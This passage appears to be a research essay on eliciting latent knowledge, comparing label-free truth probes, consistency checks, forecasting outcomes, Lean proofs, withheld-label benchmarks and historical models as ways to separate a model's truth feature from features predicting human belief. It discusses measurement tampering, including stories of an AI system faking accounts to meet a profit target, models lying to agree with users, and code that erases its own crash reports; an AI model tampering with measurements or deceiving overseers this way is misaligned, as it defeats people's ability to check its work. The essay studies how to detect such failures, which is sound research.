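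This weakens Burns's test, which treats confidence as a sign of knowledge, because the methods in this experiment were about as confident where there was nothing to know. A feature that is confident even in those cases would beat a belief feature on the machine code without tracking whether the code works. The experiment also doesn't show what the probes were reading. Many people have firm opinions about gun rights, so a probe that reads opinion might be confident there too.

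The 100 snippets with an unseen setting can serve as a useful control group, because the model lacks the information needed to answer them. The researcher would then require a feature to give confident outputs on the machine code and uncertain outputs on the control. The truth feature meets both requirements, the ordinary belief feature fails the first, and a feature that is always confident fails the second.

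However, a truth probe may not give a value near 0.5 on questions outside the model's knowledge. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sixteen open models to separate true statements from all others, including statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then retrained the probes with the invented statements counted as true. Up to 40% of the truth judgments flipped, with the largest change among word definitions. When they instead counted statements from well-known fiction as true, such as one about the location of Bikini Bottom, at most 8.2% flipped.

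Some movement is unavoidable when the labels change so much, but the contrast with fiction suggests that unfamiliar statements have no fixed position between "true" and "false" in the activations, and that a probe's output on them depends heavily on its training. A truth probe trained only on clear cases may therefore give high or low confidence on the control snippets for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

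### Mistakes that break the rules of logic

Testing features for consistency requires neither labels nor questions beyond human ability. The negation rule behind contrast-consistent search is unlikely to distinguish a feature that tracks reviewers' beliefs from one that tracks the truth, since a reviewer who is sure that code is sound is also sure that it isn't flawed. More demanding consistency rules are more likely to separate the two.

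One such rule links a whole to its parts. A snippet is sound only if every function in it is, so

$$P(\text{snippet sound}) \le P(\text{function sound}).$$

People seem to break rules like this, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did when they passed summaries that contained an unsupported sentence. Reviewers might pass a snippet with probability 0.95 even though it contains a bad function that they would pass with probability only 0.2 if they saw it alone. An accurate belief feature would reproduce both numbers and break the rule by 0.75, whereas the truth feature would give both the snippet and the function a low probability and follow the rule.

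Other checks require several steps of reasoning. For instance, a feature might give a probability of 0.95 to each of these statements:

- The list of customers can be empty.
- When it is empty, the search function returns nothing.
- The billing function crashes when it receives nothing from the search function.

If the snippet passes the search result to the billing function, the three statements together imply a flaw. The probability that at least one of them is false is at most $3 \times 0.05 = 0.15$, so the probability that the snippet is sound can't exceed 0.15. Reviewers who would accept each statement but never put the three together approve the snippet anyway, and a feature that predicts their judgments will assign a probability of 0.95 to the snippet being sound.

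Both checks catch lapses of attention or reasoning but miss a false premise that everybody shares. If reviewers believe that an operation finishes in one step when it takes two, they will pass code with a timing error, pass each function in it and accept every consequence of their belief, so their answers will contain no contradiction. Suppose that 20 of the 50 missed flaws are lapses and 30 follow from this premise. The belief feature breaks the rules on the 20, so it scores worse than the truth feature. But a feature that predicts the answers of careful reviewers who hold the same premise follows every rule and is still wrong on the other 30.

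Consistency checks provably cannot rule out a feature that tracks the beliefs of a perfectly careful person. The idealized human in Christiano's formula takes every answer from a single probability distribution, so the answers obey every law of probability, even when they are wrong because a thief has tampered with the camera. Checking more of these laws therefore makes no difference.

The truth feature is only the model's estimate and may break some of the rules, so a researcher who keeps the most consistent feature could end up with the one for the idealized human's beliefs. One hope is that a model will put more computation into keeping its own picture of the world coherent than into keeping an imagined person's coherent. That seems plausible when the imagined person is ordinary, but nobody appears to have measured it for features of this kind.

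*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives an example of a consistent falsehood. In 1543, a user asks a model trained on Church writings whether Copernicus is right. The model honestly answers that heliocentrism is false, because that is what it learned. Its other answers about the heavens would presumably support this one, so a check for contradictions would find few.

The same research measured consistency as *mutual predictability*, which is how well a separate judge model could predict one of a model's answers from its answers to other questions. This measure correlated strongly with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. The correlation is weak evidence about truth, since people vote for answers they find convincing. Training models to be more consistent improved their ability to clear up conceptual confusion, according to a language-model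 judge. But neither this training nor training on the study's other indirect measures made forecasts of real events more accurate.

### Why contrast-consistent search cannot choose

Burns and colleagues built their method on the expectation that few features besides truth would satisfy its consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues proved in their first theorem that any yes/no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Their second theorem covers probes that fit imperfectly, as real probes do.

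Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. The consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, and the probe's average answer is "yes" with probability 0.85. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is then $(0.1 - 0.2)^2$, again 0.01, but the answer becomes "no", because the probability of "yes" is only 0.15. The original confidence term slightly favours low numbers, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats high and low numbers alike. With that version, a researcher can reverse the probe's answers on any set of questions without changing the sum of the two terms.

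In the code example, somebody could therefore take a probe for the truth feature, reverse it on the 50 missed flaws, and get a probe for the belief feature with exactly the same score, so the formula cannot separate the two. The theorems don't establish whether a linear probe can express the reversed version or whether training would produce it. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

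The researchers designed the experiments to examine prominence. In the simplest one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt for Chinchilla. All the label-free methods dropped to chance at judging whether the review was favourable. Two of them, one that looks for the main direction of variation in the activations and one that looks for two clusters, had mostly learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 random starts, but many of its probes detected the word perfectly.

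The probes that learned the character Alice's opinion instead of the right answer were no less consistent. Alice holds one opinion about each text, so her answers satisfy the negation rule as well as correct answers do. Even in the company test, where the other label-free methods were mostly unaffected by her wrong answers, a plot of the activations showed clusters for her opinion as well as for the topic. With an instruction-tuned model, however, the review experiment gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

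The consistency condition may contribute little to the results of contrast-consistent search. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, ignores the condition, yet its predictions agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons's calculation, based on the original results, that a principal-component method is roughly 97–98% as effective as contrast-consistent search.

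In a 2023 summary, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search would not be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general. They expected richer checks to remove distractions like "Banana" but not features for other people's beliefs, which naturally satisfy such checks. The expectation about belief features rests on an argument about how capable models will probably represent people, because the experiments tested only the negation rule. In a talk about this work, one of the researchers suggested looking inside the model for differences in how it represents truth and other things. The intervention test is one version of that idea.

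### A professor's answer and a political leaning

Canavan and colleagues tested whether newer methods do better. For each problem, they gave each method unlabeled examples of the hard task and a language model trained only to predict the next token. Some methods also had labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The simplest methods prompt the model directly. Others feed the model's own answers back to it as examples over several rounds, or train a probe on its activations.

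In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the more correct of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers then added a sentence in which an unsure speaker reports that a professor gave one of the two answers, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense affected most by less than 2.

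Canavan and colleagues conclude that agreement with a character is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense. They are probably right, but a professor's opinion is also evidence, and a small model that is unsure of the sum might reasonably lean towards an expert's answer, so some of the fall could come from the model's best estimates of the correct answer. That explanation would be less plausible for a model that can easily work out the sum itself.

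The test on political statements doesn't have this weakness. It used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, in which factual correctness and political leaning were uncorrelated. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and all but the ensembles of principal components still followed it when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. In a similar test on comments from a news site, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods detected toxicity about as well as they detected sexual explicitness, or better.

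The labels for factual correctness in LIAR are fact-checkers' verdicts, so a feature that predicts what an informed person would conclude would score very well on them. The test therefore shows that political leaning can displace both the truth feature and the belief feature, but it couldn't have distinguished those two from each other.

The proportion of correct examples in the training set also matters, and nobody can check it without labels. Contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method did much worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct than when correct and incorrect solutions were evenly mixed. Surprisingly, when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with the even mix or better. Most code that reaches a reviewer is presumably correct, which is closer to the case where these methods did worse.

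Canavan and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first, *ensembling*, combines up to 256 probes, either random ones or the leading principal components. One version takes a majority vote across the probes, reversing any that disagree with the emerging majority. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labels. The second repair trains a single probe on both the easy labels and the consistency formula. Each method helped in some tests, as the principal components did on LIAR, but none was reliable.

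These repairs are less likely to work against the belief feature than the results suggest. Everybody can tell which of two numbers is larger, so the truth feature and the belief feature both give the correct answer to every easy question. Easy labels can rule out political leaning or the professor's opinion, which are useless for comparing numbers, but not the belief feature. Voting has a similar limit, because if most of the probes read some mixture of truth and human opinion, the majority will reflect whichever is stronger.

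In another way, the experiments were harder than the real problem. Alice's verdicts, the professor's answers and the political leanings were uncorrelated with the correct answers, so a probe that learned one of them did no better than chance. A probe that learned the belief feature in the code example would be right 95% of the time. This mistake would do less damage, but a researcher would be much less likely to notice it.

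### Truth probes and common misconceptions

Widely held beliefs that researchers know to be false offer a more direct test. Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common misconceptions. With a plain prompt, the probes had poor accuracy on Chinchilla. They did better when the researchers prompted the model for literal answers that avoid popular myths, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a professor. Differences between prompts were less systematic in other models.

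This fits the idea that the plain prompt brings out what people commonly say. But poor accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the popular ones, and in the plain setting the activations didn't clearly separate true from false. The researchers more cautiously conclude that the methods respond to prompt details that shouldn't affect a truth detector.

The historical-belief experiment in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives more reason for optimism, because its truth probe scored the mistakes of past eras almost as low as claims that people of those eras rejected. The paper also tests consistency. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, had it assert one of the figure's false beliefs, and then asked a question whose answer depended on that belief. In a separate test, they challenged the assertion by saying that many experts disagree.

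| Training | Reasons from the false belief | Defends it when challenged | Shift in the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 34.5% | 14.2% | +0.05 |
| Longer character training | 70.1% | 62.3% | +0.12 |

In the last column, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. After the longer training, the model drew the right consequences from a false belief in 70% of cases, while the truth probe moved only about an eighth of the way towards "true". A model can evidently work out much of what follows from a belief that its truth probe still scores as mostly false. This counts against using consistency to choose between features, because a simulated person's answers can be fairly coherent too. However, the test covers one consequence at a time and measures the model's answers rather than a belief feature.

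Informed people today don't believe any of these misconceptions, so a probe that classifies them correctly may still be reading the belief feature. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds consistent truth directions only in capable models, and acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. It also raises the question of how such probes would perform on systems more intelligent than people.

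Even recent tests designed to challenge truth probes leave out the cases that would separate the two features. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's usual belief while the model plays a character who denies it. The researchers sample five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary role and discard the question if those answers don't match the accepted truth. This filter makes sense for a study of lying, which needs questions the model can answer, but it removes every question on which the model shares a human error and every question on which the model is right and the accepted answer is wrong.

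## Answers that do not come from human judgement

If code crashes on a customer's computer, it was flawed, whatever the reviewers thought. So trusted labels fail on disputed inputs only when they record what careful people conclude today. A few other kinds of answer don't have this limitation, at least not in the same form. An event can settle a forecast, a program can check a proof, an experimenter can withhold information from the labelers, and someone may have recorded a fact that others can only guess. People still help produce each of these answers, so their errors can enter elsewhere.

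### Outcomes that arrive later

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes/no questions about events in the news. For each question, the model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. Its reward depended on the outcome $y$, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no:

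$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting its actual probability estimate, so agreeing with the experts does not improve its score when the experts are wrong.

The researchers scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. The researchers all work for the company whose platform generated the training data, so an outside replication would increase confidence in the result.

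Outcomes can expose mistaken expectations, including those of experts, but one outcome says little about a probability. Suppose informed people give events of some kind a 70% chance, the truth feature gives them 90%, and 90% is correct. The average evidence per event in favour of the truth feature is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.17 \text{ bits}.$$

At that rate, it takes about 40 independent events to reach odds of 100 to 1. If people say 80% and the correct figure is 85%, it takes about 550. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, ask for forecasts of each event on several dates and score each forecast against the result. This gives the model more to learn from, but ten forecasts of one election still depend on a single result.

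Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting market. Its lead over four frontier models was largest on questions where the market was undecided. Its overall lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was tiny, 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions. An undecided market also resembles the machine code that reviewers know they can't read. An event that market prices implied was nearly certain, but that never happened, would be a closer match to a missed flaw.

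Scoring a forecast also requires a judgement about what happened. Turtel and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine outcomes from later news reports, and they discarded questions that it could not settle with high confidence. The model was not given the forecasts, so they expect its errors to act as noise. That is reasonable for random slips, but a mistake that all the newspapers repeat would be predictable. They also give a court's decision as an example of an objective outcome. What the court decided is an objective fact, but the court may have convicted the wrong person.

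Crashes can reveal flaws, but a year without a crash does not prove that a snippet is sound. In the earlier example, crashes exposed 15 of the 50 missed flaws. If the researcher labels snippets "sound" after a year without a crash, the other 35 flawed snippets get the wrong label, and the belief feature matches 35 of the 50 labels. The researcher should therefore label snippets that crash as flawed and leave the others unlabelled.

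### Proofs that a machine checks

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects an argument with a gap even if every expert found it convincing. As *FaithformBench* (2026) explains, this gives a trusted way to establish that a formal statement is true, by proving it, or false, by proving its negation. But such a proof doesn't establish that the formal statement is *faithful*, meaning that it expresses the same claim as the original sentence.

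*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) A faithful version says that for every nonempty compact set $K$ and every continuous function $f$ on it,

$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K: \; f(y) \le f(x).$$

In words, $f$ is at least as large at a single point $x$ as at every other point. A second version omits the word "nonempty", which makes it false because an empty set has no point where $f$ could reach its maximum. A third version reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \le f(x)$. This is trivially true, since $x$ can be $y$ itself.

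Somebody can prove the negation of the second version, and the kernel can check that proof, which shows that the version is false. The kernel will also accept a one-line proof of the third version, so the theorem seems proved although nobody has proved it. The English sentence doesn't mention empty sets, so a person has to decide that the mathematician meant the first version and not the second.

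Such decisions are common. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collects 227 statements from university textbooks. None has an official formal version, and a single statement can have several faithful ones. The paper marks 18 of the statements as false as written or as missing context. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate verdict, "not decidable", for sentences whose reasonable readings would lead to different judgements.

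Translation can also fail most often on incorrect steps, where the check matters most. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't process such a statement, so the system corrected the slip to continue. A sympathetic reader might do the same without noticing. The false step can then pass the check, and its label agrees with the belief feature.

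Programmers can prove that code meets a specification in much the same way. In an earlier version of the code example, 20 of the 50 missed flaws were lapses of attention or reasoning, and 30 came from the false belief that an operation finishes in one step. An attempted proof could expose the 20 lapses. But if the people who formally describe the processor share the false belief, a snippet with a timing error will meet the specification, and the kernel will accept the proof.

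### Information withheld from the labelers

An experimenter can also choose labelers who know less than other people do. For example, beginners could label the code while the experimenter holds back experts' verdicts. If the beginners miss 200 flaws and the experts catch 150 of them, the experimenter can test whether a method that learns only from the beginners finds those 150. The beginners stand in for today's experts, and the experts stand in for better-informed people in the future.

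This test can expose any mistake that beginners make and experts don't, but not the 50 flaws that both groups miss. It is also easier than the real problem, because the model was trained on what experts wrote about the 150 flaws, while nobody has written about flaws that nobody understands.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, withhold facts about what happened instead of expert opinions. *Measurement tampering* makes every measurement indicate success when the desired outcome did not occur. One of their four datasets represents the diamond-in-the-vault scenario as short Python programs. In each program, a protector and a robber act on the vault, a list that initially contains a diamond. The program then measures the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, and checks whether the vault's printed description contains the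 word "Diamond". In one example, all three measurements are positive even though the robber has removed the diamond, because he leaves a rock that is just as hard and altered functions return the expected shine and description.

The learner gets two sets of programs. In the *trusted* set, which the researchers built from 29 simple action templates, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* set adds 76 harder templates, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. The learner gets the measurements for both sets but never the true answers for the untrusted one. On trusted programs, a feature for "the diamond is there" and a feature for "every measurement will be positive" always agree, so that set cannot distinguish them.

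One simple method is to train only on the trusted set. Roger and colleagues expect this to work if the untrusted set is not too different and if the truth is easier to compute than the measurements. It failed on a dataset of stories in which an AI system has a profit target and sometimes fakes the accounts. Probes trained on the trusted stories tended to rank faked successes above real ones, which is worse than guessing.

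Another method uses disagreements between the measurements. If the vault seems to contain something as shiny as a diamond but its description doesn't mention one, an attempt at tampering may have partly failed. A probe trained to recognize such inconsistencies also helped detect successful tampering, and it beat the simple methods on three of the four datasets. On the stories, it scored far below a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. For the diamond, the paper calls the remaining gap large in one place and small in another.

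The remaining dataset is the closest to the code example. One of its faulty functions should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes both its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines. No method came much closer to the score of a probe trained on the true answers than the simple methods did. The model had trouble even predicting the test results, so the failure may be due more to the model's limited ability than to the choice of feature.

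Human judgement enters this benchmark through its design. Roger and colleagues wrote the diamond templates by hand, so the programs contain only tricks that people thought of. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's answer to whether the company really made the money. The researchers also used the hidden answers to choose which methods to present in the main text, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on a new problem.

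In the post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers guess that detecting measurement tampering is the most important and tractable class of problems in eliciting latent knowledge. A commenter objects that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Code is a mixed case. Tests, logs and crash reports provide several measurements, but if they all miss a flaw, they still agree with one another. No direct successor to the benchmark seems to have appeared.

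### Facts that people guess badly

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task of telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers were on record. On 100 test pairs, five annotators were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The label-free method reached 80%, as did training on the recorded answers. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so a check for contradictions would not have revealed their mistakes.

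A record like this can separate the two features with only a few answers. Suppose the truth feature is right on 80% of pairs, the belief feature is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$ of pairs, and the record matches the truth feature on $0.32/0.44 \approx 73\%$ of those. Fifteen recorded answers on disputed pairs would then favour the truth feature 97% of the time. In the code example, 16 human labels on disputed snippets favoured the belief feature 99.8% of the time.

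However, the belief feature is supposed to predict informed people, which the five annotators were not. A specialist in writing style might do much better than 60%, and a feature that predicts the specialist could match the record about as well as the truth feature does. Some authors may also have misreported their gender. When the researchers tested the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun.

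Old books record mistakes that experts once shared. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Its belief feature, if it has one, would predict what an informed person of that time believed, and researchers today have answers that none of the writers of those texts had. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, also lists a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could use such a family to see how a feature changes once the training texts contain the correction of a mistake.

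This would be a stricter test than the Victorian-belief probe, because the model in that experiment had also read modern science. The researcher could still use the false statements from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which leave out anything still debatable. But the test would then still rely on human judgement, because those statements count as false by today's consensus. It also covers only mistakes that people eventually corrected.

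It requires a model that is more accurate than its authors on at least some questions, and TypewriterLM may not be capable enough. It scores 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing scores about 25% and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scores 51.6%. The larger model talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on texts published before 1931, may be a better candidate. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model wrote the decoding function for a simple cipher when given the encoding function. Its answer differed from the encoding function by only one character, but it suggests some grasp of inverse functions in programming, a subject its training texts could hardly have taught. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* also offers a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation for comparisons with modern models.

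Later knowledge can leak into these models. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their texts, and TypewriterLM assigns lower probability to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, as a model without later knowledge should. But they report that talkie could name the person who was US president in 1936. A correct answer from such a model might therefore come from leaked later knowledge. Nobody appears to have tested truth features on historical models.

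### The rival that predicts the check

These answers can rule out a feature that predicts what people believe now, but not a *checker feature*, which predicts what the checking process would return. If the process gives correct answers on the labeled inputs, the checker feature and the truth feature both match every label. The checker feature is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a procedure. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem allows for this outcome even when all the feedback is correct.

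| Source of the label | What the checker feature predicts | Where it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | what reporters will write | events that they misunderstand or miss |
| Crashes | whether a snippet will crash within a year | flaws that rarely cause a crash |
| Proofs | whether the formal version has a proof | sentences that the formal version misrepresents |
| Withheld information | the experimenter's answer | mistakes that the experimenter shares |
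| Personal records | what the person reported | false reports |

The checker feature causes no errors on inputs where the process would work, even if nobody runs the process there. In the code example, if the feature flags every snippet that reviewers reject or that would crash within a year, it misses 35 flaws, compared with 50 for the belief feature. One in 15 of the snippets it passes is then flawed, instead of one in 11. But all the remaining errors are on inputs where neither reviewers nor crashes provide a correct label.

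How likely training is to return a checker feature depends on the process that produces the answers. Language models learn from many news reports, so a prediction of what reporters will write could be as prominent as a prediction of what people believe. The training text probably contains much less evidence of Lean's verdicts on badly translated sentences.

Combining sources helps because they fail in different ways. A feature that predicts news reports doesn't necessarily predict proofs, and a feature that predicts either doesn't necessarily predict what bloggers say about themselves. A feature that predicts all three is more likely to be the truth feature, although it could instead predict what people would eventually discover. Such a feature would be good enough for most purposes, but it would classify "the diamond is safe" as true if a thief had swapped the diamond for a forgery that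 nobody could ever detect.

### From cases people can check to cases they cannot

A researcher who uses one of these sources is relying on *easy-to-hard generalization*, the hope that a feature chosen on inputs people can check will stay right on inputs they can't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, give the most direct evidence in its favour. They measured accuracy on hard questions after giving a model easy labeled examples, hard labeled examples or none, and calculated

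$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{None}}{\text{Hard} - \text{None}}.$$

If a model's accuracy is 50% without examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gain from hard examples. For Llama 2 70B, this share was usually between 70% and 100%, on questions that ranged from primary-school science to university subjects. In some settings, easy examples were better than hard ones, because people make more mistakes when they label hard questions. This happened when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

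Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may lead the model to answer from a representation of truthfulness that doesn't depend on difficulty, which would be the feature the researcher wants. But people had reliably answered all of the hard test questions, so a human-belief feature could have produced the same scores. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task if they can't evaluate the results.

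Even on questions with known answers, the evidence is mixed on whether training on easy problems helps with harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) finds that it helped under every method except plain fine-tuning. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds a limited benefit, which was greatest when the training and test questions were similar in difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on hard problems could also solve easy ones, while those trained on easier problems did not improve in the same way on harder ones. Hase and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gain on university science, while training on third-grade questions recovered only 57%.

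These results mostly concern how well models solve problems. Reading an estimate that a model already has, as a researcher does with a probe, might be easier than teaching the model something new. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts and poorly on harder factual tasks, whatever the prompt. Probes trained on one of the harder tasks were nearly perfect, so the activations contained the answer, but apparently not in a form that the original probe could read. Adding labels from an easy task also failed to make the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested reliable.

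The variety of training examples may matter as much as their difficulty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they failed to detect lies that a model told in order to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types of examples did well on each of them, so the model had a direction that worked for every type tested, but the researchers needed examples of every type to find it.

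For code, the checkable snippets would have to include some that reviewers misjudge. Similarly, for models that answer honestly in some contexts and deceptively in others, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive examples when labeled deceptive examples exist.

The reviewers' mistakes on the checkable snippets should also have similar causes to their mistakes on the snippets that nobody can check. Otherwise a feature could fit the known mistakes for too narrow a reason. In the renaming test, for example, a feature that merely ignores function names would fit them. It should also be hard to tell which snippets are checkable. If the checkable ones are all short, as the trusted functions in Roger and colleagues' benchmark were, a probe can match the truth on short code and the test results on long code without contradicting any label.

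A researcher can partly test whether a choice of feature carries over. For example, they could choose a feature using flaws that cause a crash within a week, then test it on flaws that take a month and flaws that take a year. If accuracy stays the same, that is some reason to trust the feature on a flaw that would take ten years. But it is little reason to trust the feature on code that erases its own crash reports, because such code would never appear in any of the three groups.
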